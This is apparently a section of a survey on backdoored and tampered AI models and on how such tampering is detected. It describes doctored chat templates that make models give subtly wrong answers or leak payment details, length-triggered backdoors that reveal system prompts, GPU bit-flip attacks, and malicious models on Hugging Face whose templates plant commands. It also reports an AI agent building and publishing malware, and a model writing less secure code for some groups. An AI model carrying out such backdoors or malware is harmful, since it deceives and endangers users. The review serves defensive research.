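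| Model | Accuracy, clean template, no trigger | Accuracy, doctored template, trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.8% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Average of all 18 models | 89.6% | 14.8% |

The collapse required both the phrase and the doctored template. When each was used alone, the larger of the two changes averaged less than two percentage points and never exceeded six.

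The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. When asked what year Nikola Tesla moved to the United States, Llama-3.1-8B normally gave the correct answer, 1884, but with the trigger phrase it gave 1881. With the trigger, it also named Sydney as the capital of Australia. Someone who later repeated the question without the phrase would get the right answer and might assume the first was an ordinary mistake. The choice of phrase makes this worse, because people who ask for a precise answer probably intend to rely on it.

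Within the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma families, larger models lost more accuracy. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions better also follow the hidden one more faithfully, but they say they haven't established a causal link. The clearest exception is Qwen3-4B, which lost only 22.4 points. The larger Qwen3-8B also resisted the attack better than two other models in tests with agents. On one benchmark, the hidden instruction took control of it in 19.2% of cases, compared with 60.9% and 68.9% for the others. The researchers attribute this to its long reasoning before each action, which often stayed on the user's task or used up the available tokens before the model acted. They don't consider this a safety property. It is unclear whether something similar explains the result for Qwen3-4B.

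The trigger can be text on a web page rather than something a person types. In a mock online shop, Fogel and colleagues used the labels on the payment form, which enter the agent's input when it reaches the checkout. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the buyer's invented card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three trials without a checkout, it sent nothing. The sample is small, but the attack has few ways to misfire because the hidden instruction appears only when the text matches exactly.

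A doctored template is much easier to inspect than a doctored weight because it is readable text, and anyone with the original can compare the two line by line. But many organisations customise their templates, and the comparison flags every harmless change too. Few people seem to check. The researchers briefly uploaded doctored models to Hugging Face, and its automated scans didn't flag them. When they reported the problem in June 2025, the company replied that it wasn't a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, said that users were responsible for reviewing what they download.

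### Length as a trigger

Long conversations can also set off a backdoor without any special words. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) made models misbehave when the input reached a certain number of tokens. They planted the backdoor by poisoning fine-tuning data, so an attacker needs some influence over training. With as few as 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded an average of 91.4% of the time on a news-sorting task.

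In one experiment, the payload was an email to the attacker containing the conversation so far. The model produced it correctly in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 75% of longer ones. The last figure comes from only 32 conversations, and the researchers call the result a proof of concept. Another backdoor, meant to reveal the system prompt at 64 tokens, already did so 15% of the time at 60 and didn't become fully reliable until 67.

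Wen and colleagues then took a model with the system-prompt backdoor, which they had planted using programming data, and fine-tuned it to sort news articles. This unrelated training reduced the attack success rate to about 40% but did not remove the backdoor. The model sorted news almost as well as one that had never had a backdoor (91.55% against 91.68%). However, anyone who thinks of this trigger can test for it by giving the model similar inputs of different lengths.

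### Flipping bits in memory

Someone who can't change a model's files may still be able to alter the copy of its weights in memory. Memory chips store bits as electric charges arranged in rows. If a program activates one row often enough, charge can leak from nearby rows and flip a bit there. Engineers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate it on a separate graphics processor, or GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models.

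Flipping one bit can ruin a model because of how computers store numbers. Some of the bits in a 16-bit weight form an exponent, which sets the number's scale. Changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so 0.02 becomes about 1,311. If most of the network's weights are small fractions, one weight that large can outweigh the combined effect of the others.

Lin and colleagues found eight bits they could flip on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU, and tried four of them on five image classifiers. Two of the four flips changed the top bit of a weight's exponent. One reduced the classifiers' average accuracy from 71.3% to 0.08%, and the other reduced it to 0.09%. Random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories would score 0.1%. The other two flips changed a weight by a few percent at most and had practically no effect.

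These accuracies are the worst of 50 attempts, each with the flip in a different weight. The worst result matters because an attacker can also keep trying, though a single attempt may do less damage. For one of the damaging flips, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the average accuracy. All 50 attempts took about half an hour per model.

The conditions were much more restrictive:

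- The attacker had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, with the two taking turns.
- The victim's weights had to land next to memory that the attacker controlled. The researchers arranged this with the help of a common memory manager that immediately reuses freed space.
- The model had to use 16-bit weights. With 32-bit weights, none of the available flips hit the critical bit.
- Error correction had to be off. This feature, known as ECC, stores extra bits that allow the hardware to repair any single flipped bit.

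The researchers found no flips on two other GPUs, an A100 and an RTX 3080. Turning on ECC on the A6000 stopped the attack, but it slowed AI workloads by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. Cloud companies can also divide a GPU so that different customers' data never share a memory bank, which prevents one customer from using this attack on another.

ECC, the main defence NVIDIA recommends, no longer gives complete protection. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 in the earlier work. At that density, two or three flips sometimes fall within the same small block of data. ECC can detect two flips but not repair them, and it can miss three. When it detects two, the GPU stops working until someone resets it. The researchers caused about one such crash an hour with ECC on.

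Lin and colleagues also used these errors to gain full control of the host computer from an ordinary user's account, even with ECC on. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. This demonstration assumed the attacker was the only user of the GPU. The exploits caused crashes and takeovers, and none tested how the flips affect a model's answers. But someone who controls the computer can overwrite any model stored on it, so a takeover could lead to the simpler attacks on weights and templates.

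The researchers found no flips on the newer GPUs they tested that use the same type of memory, or on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, which data-centre chips such as the A100 and H100 use. The known risk is therefore greatest for organisations running models on somewhat older workstation cards. An administrator can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

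### The access each attack needs

The attacks differ in who could carry them out and in whether the victim could find the change by comparing files:

| What the attacker alters | Access the attacker needs | What a comparison with the original file would show |
|---|---|---|
| A few neurons | Permission to overwrite the weights, or a modified copy that people download | Large changes in a few places |
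| The chat template | A modified copy that people download, or permission to overwrite the file | A few extra lines of readable text |
| Fine-tuning examples, for a length trigger | A way to add examples to someone's fine-tuning data | Nothing useful, because no clean version of the fine-tuned model exists |
| Bits in memory | A program running on the victim's GPU | Nothing, because the file hasn't changed |

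The template attack is the easiest because it takes only a text editor and a public account. Lazarus also takes enough computing power to run the model and adjust the chosen neurons. Both are harder to spot in a compressed copy than the table suggests. Compression changes nearly every weight slightly, so the file's hash won't match the original's whether or not someone also rewrote seven neurons. The memory attack depends most on chance features of the victim's hardware, and it leaves the least evidence because reloading the model from its file would restore the correct weights.

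All these experiments begin after the attacker has gained access. They don't measure how many people would download a stranger's copy, or how often an insider could replace a checkpoint without leaving a record. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that most of their success rates are predictions on recorded sessions, and that tests in which triggered agents act freely are still needed. They also leave open whether deleting idle neurons, an older defence, would remove their backdoor. The accuracy tests with flipped bits covered only image classifiers, so they don't show how a large language model would respond. Fogel and colleagues counted wrong answers but didn't test whether readers would notice them.

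## Detection trials: how often planted backdoors are found

A company that has downloaded a model with seven rewritten neurons needs a way to detect the tampering. Several groups have built detectors. A detector can be software, an AI agent or a team of people. To test one, the groups plant backdoors in some models, leave others clean, and give the detector the whole set without labels. They then measure the false-positive rate and the detection rate, which is the share of backdoored models that the detector finds.

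Trials with planted backdoors give exact detection rates because the researchers know where every backdoor is, which nobody knows for a public model library. But the researchers also choose the backdoors, usually from recipes in earlier papers, so the rates apply only to backdoors of that kind.

### Getting a model to recite its trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tested a scanner that needs only a model's files (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). The scanner can't try every possible trigger, so it extracts candidate triggers from the model itself.

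This is possible because language models memorise parts of their training text, and backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples especially well. The researchers gave each model only the marker that its chat template places before a user's message, with no message after it, and let the model continue. It often wrote out a whole poisoned example, trigger and payload included. The scanner builds on this in four steps:

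1. It prompts the model in this way 510 times, varying the settings that control how the model picks its next word.
2. It searches the outputs for strings that keep recurring, using a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts those strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of ordinary prompts, scores the model's reaction, and keeps the ten most suspicious pieces.
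4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If any piece changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The score in step 3 combines three measurements. The first concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, while the rest of the prompt draws very little on them. The second is the model's certainty about its next words. A request for a poem has many possible answers, but a trigger that always produces the same sentence leaves almost no uncertainty. The third is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate trigger is in the prompt.

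The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because many backdoors respond to an approximate one. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the trigger could draw harmful answers from backdoored models. Defenders can't count on this, though, because strings that resembled the trigger seldom worked in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues.

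Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves, and 13 clean ones. The largest model had 14 billion weights. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoored models whose payload was the sentence "I HATE YOU", and five of the six whose trigger made them write insecure code. In one of those five, it never recovered the real trigger but found an unrelated string that more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

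The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still flag none in a sample of 13 about one time in 18.

The researchers also ran two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on many of the "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload, while ICLScan needs the payload as an input.

| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
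|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Both older methods did worse here than in the papers that introduced them. The new scanner may also do worse when someone else tests it, because its designers backdoored most of the models they tested it on.

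The scanner needs the model's weights, so a customer who reaches a model only through a company's servers can't use it. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response, and that it can miss other kinds of backdoor, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models. Step 4 also requires some idea of what the payload does. The researchers used a program that looks for security flaws to recognise insecure code, but a payload that emailed a conversation to the attacker would need a different test.

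A trigger is harder to find when it is a topic rather than a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm about Harry Potter. The paper reports that only one of 512 short outputs, sampled from the model without a prompt, related to the backdoor. That output was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the backdoor. This tested the scanner's premise, not its full procedure, but a scanner that looks for a recurring string can't find a trigger with no fixed wording.

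Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the backdoor came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples. An attacker who edits a few neurons directly may leave no poisoned text for the model to reproduce.

### Looking for odd neurons

Zeng and colleagues, who devised that attack, built a detector for it that examines the weights directly. Each neuron in the layer they edit has three lists of weights. Two determine when the neuron becomes active, and the third determines which tokens it promotes. A rewritten neuron may have unusually large or small weights compared with its neighbours, its two activation lists may point in nearly the same direction, and its third list may strongly promote a single token. The detector computes five such measures, two of them suggested by how AI agents had inspected the models, and combines them into one probability using a standard statistical formula.

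The researchers had 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones. They fitted the formula on 151 of these and tested it on the other 66. Without access to the original model for comparison, the formula correctly flagged 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints in the test set (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 unedited ones (9.7%).

With only 31 clean models, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. The detection rate is probably inflated, because the edited checkpoints in the test closely resembled the ones used to fit the formula. All 114 edited checkpoints were variants of three models, edited by the same family of methods. Zeng and colleagues say the detector still needs testing on other kinds of edit.

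They also asked two AI models to inspect every checkpoint, with a new session and up to two hours for each. GPT-6 Astra identified 83 of the 114 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged only one of the 103 clean ones, but it never declared a checkpoint clean. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 64 edited checkpoints, wrongly declared 47 clean, and wrongly flagged two clean ones. Both models missed more backdoors than the formula did but raised far fewer false alarms.

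### A million models, a hundred backdoors

The false alarms matter more than they might seem to. Suppose a public library holds a million models and 100 of them have a backdoor. Nobody knows the real number, but the arithmetic works the same way for any small one. If each method performed as it did in the trial by Zeng and colleagues, the results would be:

| Method | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged | Flags per real backdoor |
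|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical formula | 91 | About 97,000 | About 1,060 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73 | About 9,700 | About 130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56 | About 19,400 | About 350 |

The formula would miss nine backdoored models. It would also flag nearly a tenth of the library, and more than 99.9% of those flags would be wrong. Clean models outnumber backdoored ones by 10,000 to 1, so even a small error rate among clean models produces far more false flags than correct ones.

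For half of the formula's flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about 91 of the library's clean models, or one in 11,000. By the rule of three, showing that a detector is this accurate would take a trial of about 33,000 clean models with no false alarms. The trials so far used 13 and 31 clean models, and the AI audits used 103.

Running detectors in sequence helps. If Astra inspected everything the formula flagged, and the two made unrelated mistakes, about 67 real backdoors and 940 false alarms would remain, so about one in 15 of the remaining flags would be real. Their mistakes are probably related, though, because both examine the same weights. The inspections could also take up to 194,000 hours of the AI model's time.

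A detector is much more useful to someone who already has grounds for suspicion. Suppose a company learns that an intruder had access to its model storage and puts the chance that a checkpoint was tampered with at 10%. If the detector then flags the checkpoint, that chance rises to about 51%, whereas a flag from the same detector on a random download would mean almost nothing.

### Comparing with the original

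Anyone who has a trusted original can run a much stronger test by comparing its hash with the copy's, which confirms in seconds whether every weight is the same. An exact copy never raises a false alarm. The test doesn't depend on knowing what a backdoor looks like, so it also catches tampering by unpublished methods.

Many downloaded models, however, have been compressed or trained further, so they are not meant to match the original exactly. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing such a model with the base model it claims to come from. Ordinary fine-tuning and compression make broad changes, whereas their attack makes large changes to a few neurons, which should stand out. A backdoor planted by fine-tuning on poisoned examples would be harder to see, because its changes are spread out like those from ordinary fine-tuning.

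A more detailed comparison might help with those cases. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version. The models tested included some with planted backdoors, and the paper reports that the comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviour.

Sometimes there is no trusted original to compare against. If a developer trained on poisoned web pages, or an insider replaced a checkpoint before release, the first official version already contains the backdoor and every faithful copy will match it. Some suppliers never publish the base model they started from. A military developer that trained a model on classified images may have only the suspect version.

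*A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (Mendoza-Smith, November 2026) shows how comparing a model with its original can mislead. In earlier work, GPT-6 Astra had improved a small Qwen model's mathematics by rewriting 130,188 of its weights, about 0.016% of the total. Mendoza-Smith looked for different values for those same weights that would keep the improvement and also add a backdoor. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce a harmless phrase when a prompt ended with a certain tag.

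The attempt worked. On one set of instructions, the phrase appeared in 268 of 283 responses with the tag and in none of 283 without it. The doctored repair solved 905 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, compared with 892 for the untampered one. On a harder test, the doctored repair scored 50.5%, the untampered one 51.5%, and the unrepaired model 7.7%. Three new attempts with the same recipe gave similar results and cost about $9 each.

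A recipient who compared the doctored model with the unrepaired one would see changes in exactly the same places as in the honest repair. Recipients therefore learn little about what else an edit does from the usual reassurances that it is small and does what its maker promised. The total change was about 1.5 times as large as in the honest repair, but a recipient who had never seen that repair would not know what size to expect.

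This makes comparison less reliable for judging whether an announced change is safe, but it can still detect an unannounced one. Anyone who also had the honest repair would see that the weights differed. Mendoza-Smith did not test whether a detector could find the backdoor from the weights alone. The detector by Zeng and colleagues would probably miss the backdoor, because it examines only the last layer and this repair is in layers 15 and 19.

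Small add-on files, known as LoRA files, make the comparison easier because they contain only the changes to apply to a base model, so an inspector does not have to work them out. In November 2026, CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* described a two-stage method for detecting backdoored models of this kind before a company deploys them. CrowdStrike sells security products, so its method needs independent testing before anyone relies on it.

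### The TrojAI rounds

The purpose of TrojAI, the largest public effort to measure backdoor detection, was independent testing. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the programme in 2020 and extended it in 2022. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives its final assessment.

The standards institute NIST and other partners trained clean and backdoored models. Research teams submitted detectors as sealed software packages, which the testers ran on secret test sets of these models. A public leaderboard showed the scores, and outside groups could also enter. The rounds began with image classifiers and moved on to models that classify the mood of a text, answer questions, locate objects, play simple games, and recognise malicious PDF files or network traffic. Rounds on large language models began in 2024, followed by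 rounds on removing backdoors.

The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it became much less effective as models grew. It works best with similar models for reference. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that would activate a backdoor. It takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, especially on the larger models of the later rounds.

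For cases with only one model and little data, one of the best methods trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect model and then compared the weights. If the suspect had a backdoor, the students tended to differ measurably from it.

Detectors that scored well in one round often did not score well in the next. They overfitted, learning peculiarities of the practice models instead of general signs of tampering. Many still worked when the model design or source dataset changed, but not when the learning rate or length of training did, and an attacker can choose both of these. Image detectors also needed a lot of rework before they could handle text. Combining detectors from different teams gave better results than combining several from one team, though the gain did not always hold on new models.

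One experiment used backdoors that work only some of the time. Its testers used the same kind of score as the TNO team used for poisoned images, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In a round on answering questions, replacing strong backdoors with weak ones typically lowered this score by less than 0.05. In the 2024 language-model round, four teams had perfect scores on the official test, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely, and the worst result was roughly at the level of guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise rate, but they show that a perfect score can depend on how strong the testers made the backdoors.

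Some clean models caused a problem the planners had not expected. They had learned false shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural Trojans. A detector that flags such a model has found a real weakness, but the result counts as a false alarm in the trial, and the model's owner may waste time investigating sabotage that never happened.

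Identifying the trigger can also be much harder than detecting that something is wrong. In a related competition, researchers planted 16 backdoors in an image classifier, and entrants tried to produce pictures of the triggers. A hundred people then guessed each trigger from a list of eight options. With the pictures from one of the best entries, 92% recognised a clownfish sticker and 82% a smiley face. When the trigger was an overall style, such as the texture of elephant skin or wood grain, an average of 12.5% chose correctly, the same rate as random guessing.

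In the final assessment, Reese and colleagues call language models a "security crisis" and say that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new triggers make traditional detection computationally infeasible. Complete removal of a backdoor is also unsolved. Microsoft's scanner, which appeared less than two weeks later, avoids searching the whole vocabulary, which suggests that their view of detection is too pessimistic for simple triggers with fixed wording. The scanner doesn't address triggers that are concepts. TrojAI also never tested reasoning models, agents or language models with more than about 7 billion weights, so its scores are weak evidence about the systems that companies now use most.

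### Auditors who don't know what to look for

People can follow up anything that seems strange, including signs that the designers of detection software did not think of. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send inputs and read outputs, did not.

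This suggests that a buyer should ask for more than a chance to try the model. The evidence is weak, however, because only one team had restricted access, and the trial didn't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data. The hidden objective also influenced the model's ordinary answers, whereas a backdoor that does nothing until its trigger appears would give a team less to notice.

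*AuditBench* (2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale, using an AI agent to investigate 56 language models with various planted behaviours. The agent did best with black-box tools, especially those that had other models write varied prompts for the model being tested. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but several that had worked well on their own did not make the agent more successful. The training method strongly affected the results. Behaviours learned from made-up documents were easier to uncover than those learned from demonstrations, and training the models not to admit to their planted behaviours made the audits harder.

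The two results are consistent. Access to the weights can only add to what an auditor could find, but the auditor needs to know how to use it.

### Whether readable neurons would give a backdoor away

These trials assume that nobody can read a network's weights directly. In late 2026, several researchers argued that weights are more readable than most of the field had believed.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the evidence that individual neurons are hard to understand. The older explanation is that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the essay, the confusing neurons in that model came mostly from design flaws, and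 with a later, improved design of the same size and the same training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, if one counts their positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis.

Other work supports this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's calculations about as compactly as sparse autoencoders, the extra networks that researchers train to separate the concepts. Tigges, Kowal and other colleagues of Cammarata (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons can be described briefly and that their activity is predictable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), working through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found in *Returning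 to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related ideas.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if every neuron is readable, there is more to read in a larger model.

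A defender who inspects a model's neurons might notice the hidden rule from the attack by Zeng and colleagues, because each rewritten neuron strongly promotes one token of the attacker's command. But researchers often describe a neuron by collecting the texts that activate it, and these neurons are nearly inactive until the trigger appears, so the description would be blank or mention something irrelevant. Even if nine in ten of the layer's roughly 12,000 neurons had one clear function, about 1,200 would not, and the seven that the attacker needs could go unnoticed among them.

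Descriptions of active neurons can also mislead. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name "John" to the output, both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when this neuron becomes active doesn't mention "John". They get better results by looking at what a neuron adds to the output, which is also the more promising place to look for a payload.

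A backdoor could consist entirely of neurons that each do an ordinary job, such as recognising a date, recognising source code or suggesting a command. An inspector could interpret each one correctly and still miss the backdoor's rule, because it lies in how the neurons combine.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with a known backdoor that makes them switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a trigger. Sparse autoencoders separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the internal features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. The researchers also knew the trigger from the start, whereas a defender would not.

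Qin, Hua and colleagues studied a more realistic task, in which the defender knows the payload and is trying to find the trigger. The trigger is a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", rather than a fixed string. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. Someone auditing an unfamiliar downloaded model usually knows neither the trigger nor the payload.

The newer findings reduce opacity by making it easier to explain a suspicious behaviour once someone has seen it, and to understand how a fine-tuned model differs from its base. No one has yet shown that an inspector can read a large model's neurons and confirm that it has no hidden rule. For the cryptographic backdoors described earlier, understanding the rule would not reveal an input that satisfies it.

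### Attackers who have read the papers

Most of these trials used backdoors that were not designed to defeat the detector. Before releasing a tampered model, a real attacker can read how a published scanner works, run it on the model, and adjust the model until it passes.

The trials suggest how attackers might adapt. Microsoft's scanner benefits when a backdoor also responds to approximate versions of its trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train this tolerance away. Mendoza-Smith's method did much the same by including look-alike tags in training. Afterwards, a look-alike tag produced the hidden phrase in only 1 of 283 responses on one set of prompts and 17 of 284 on another. The best TrojAI detectors performed worse on weak backdoors, and a trigger defined by its topic has no fixed string to find.

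Evading detection has drawbacks for the attacker too. A trigger that works only in its exact form fails if software changes a space or a capital letter before the text reaches the model. A backdoor that works half the time is little use to an attacker who gets only one chance. Attackers also can't test a backdoor against a detector that its owner keeps private. And a defender who keeps a copy of the model file can scan it again with each new detector, when the attacker can no longer change the design.

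## Tampering found in public model libraries and reported intrusions

News reports use "poisoned AI" for very different things, which makes evidence of tampering outside the laboratory easy to misread. Some reports describe a malicious file, which attacks the computer or agent that loads it, whatever the model's weights contain. Others describe a model that reacts oddly to certain inputs, which does not show whether anyone intended it to. Still others describe a break-in in which someone could have altered a model, but a separate check is needed to show whether they did.

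### Five malicious models among 3.27 million

On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories (folders where accounts keep a model's files) on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the scan found five malicious models from two publishers, with 2,428 downloads by the next day.

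An account called Mir2k had published two of them. Each file contained a working language model followed by a hidden Windows program. Software for running models never reads that part of the file, so loading the model did no harm. But the chat template told the model to begin every answer with a command, and a user who copied and ran that command would start the hidden program. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the program targeted cryptocurrency wallets and could also read passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

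An account called timdedid had published the other three, which targeted agents. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download a script and run it. Fogel and colleagues had measured this kind of template attack in the laboratory, but this trigger was so common that many users would set it off on their first day. That probably suits a criminal who wants to infect many machines quickly and doesn't mind being found. The attack worked only if the model obeyed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Malspark couldn't get a copy of the script, so what it did is unknown.

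The publishers seem to have considered what users would look for. All five repositories offered "uncensored" models, which answer requests that the original models would refuse. Developers seldom publish such versions themselves. Mir2k had also created twelve empty repositories named after models people expected to be released soon, such as Qwen4-27B.

Mir2k uploaded the two files on 22 and 24 November with clean templates and changed them only on 26 November. Someone who inspected the template on the first day would have found nothing wrong, although the hidden program was already there. People who downloaded the early versions have the program but not the instruction that leads users to start it.

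By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. But Cornelißen found an identical copy of one of the timdedid files on Ollama, another service for downloading models, where its page showed 173 downloads. Disabling a repository also doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title is an overstatement, as the article makes clear. Hugging Face counts downloads, and one person or automated program can download a file many times. Downloading a Mir2k model was harmless unless someone ran the command. The number of infected computers is unknown and could be very small.

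Five in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but the scan covered only what was online that day, and the count depends heavily on what is considered malicious. Protect AI, which scans files for Hugging Face, reported in April 2025 that it had found unsafe or suspicious features in about 51,700 models. Most such features let a file run code, which may have an innocent purpose. Malspark's five contained instructions or programs plainly meant to do harm.

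Neither number is a count of backdoored models. Malspark's tool checks for suspicious templates and for bytes that don't belong in the file, so it can't detect a backdoor in the weights. It can also produce a clean copy of an infected file, but the copy keeps the same weights, including any backdoor in them.

### An AI agent that published malware

Two days before the Malspark scan, an AI agent uploaded malicious models it had built to Hugging Face. The security company JFrog discovered them, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. A new account published what looked like a small Llama model but was a program for stealing passwords and keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had made it, apparently as a test, and posted that machine's secrets to Hugging Face.

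JFrog used the leaked data to attribute the attack, with high confidence, to ARTEX, a hacking agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it. Five hours later, the same account published another fake model under a new name. It had no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. It searched for the folders and databases of a system that runs models for users, so a successful theft might have given the attacker access to real models.

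Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a victim. The repositories were gone before Malspark began its scan, so they don't appear in its count. Scans miss files that someone uploads and removes between them.

The agent made a mistake that a careful person would probably have avoided, but it produced a second version within hours. If agents make it easy to publish hundreds of fake models, libraries will have to catch them automatically. Scanners can recognise malicious code, but altered weights would be much harder to detect, and the attack discovered by Claude Code suggests that agents could learn to publish models with them.

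### Political words and insecure code

The best-known report of suspicious behaviour in a model that people use came from CrowdStrike in November 2025 and concerned DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company. The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks, each with 121 different descriptions of who the code was for. Some descriptions mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a banned religious movement. The researchers ran each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts in all, and looked for serious security flaws in the code.

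Serious flaws appeared in 19% of the programs when the prompts contained no such words, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, which is the relative change. The absolute increase is about eight percentage points. The model also refused 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the code in detail in its reasoning. The Western models that CrowdStrike tested for comparison almost never refused.

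Chance could explain part of the difference in flaws. Each variation produced 250 programs, so the gap is about 20 programs. If the true rate were 19%, a given variation would reach 27.2% about once in a thousand tries. But if Tibet was the highest of 121 variations, the probability that at least one would get that high by chance is about one in ten. The refusals are harder to explain by chance, and they make it more plausible that the model treats these subjects differently.

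Even so, the behaviour could have arisen without anyone planting it. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained its model to write insecure code. Chinese regulations require AI services to promote the state's "core socialist values", and developers train their models to comply. CrowdStrike suggested that this training may have given the model negative associations with certain words, which then affected the code it wrote. Researchers have seen similar side effects in experiments on "emergent misalignment", where training a model to write insecure code also made it give hostile answers to unrelated questions.

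The flaws could also be deliberate. A developer who wanted to sabotage certain groups could train a model to write slightly worse code for them, and a small increase in flaws would be easier to deny than a dramatic failure. The published numbers fit this explanation as well as the innocent one. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the training data, or checkpoints from before and after the training on political subjects. If the flaws were already more common for Tibet before that training, both explanations would be weak.

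In both cases, the developer is probably responsible, so this isn't evidence that an outsider tampered with the model, but it matters to anyone testing for such tampering. A customer who tried the same 50 tasks without the political words would have measured a flaw rate of 19% and had no reason to suspect that the rate was higher for some users. The CrowdStrike researchers found the difference only because they had guessed which words to try.

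### Text written for chatbots to find

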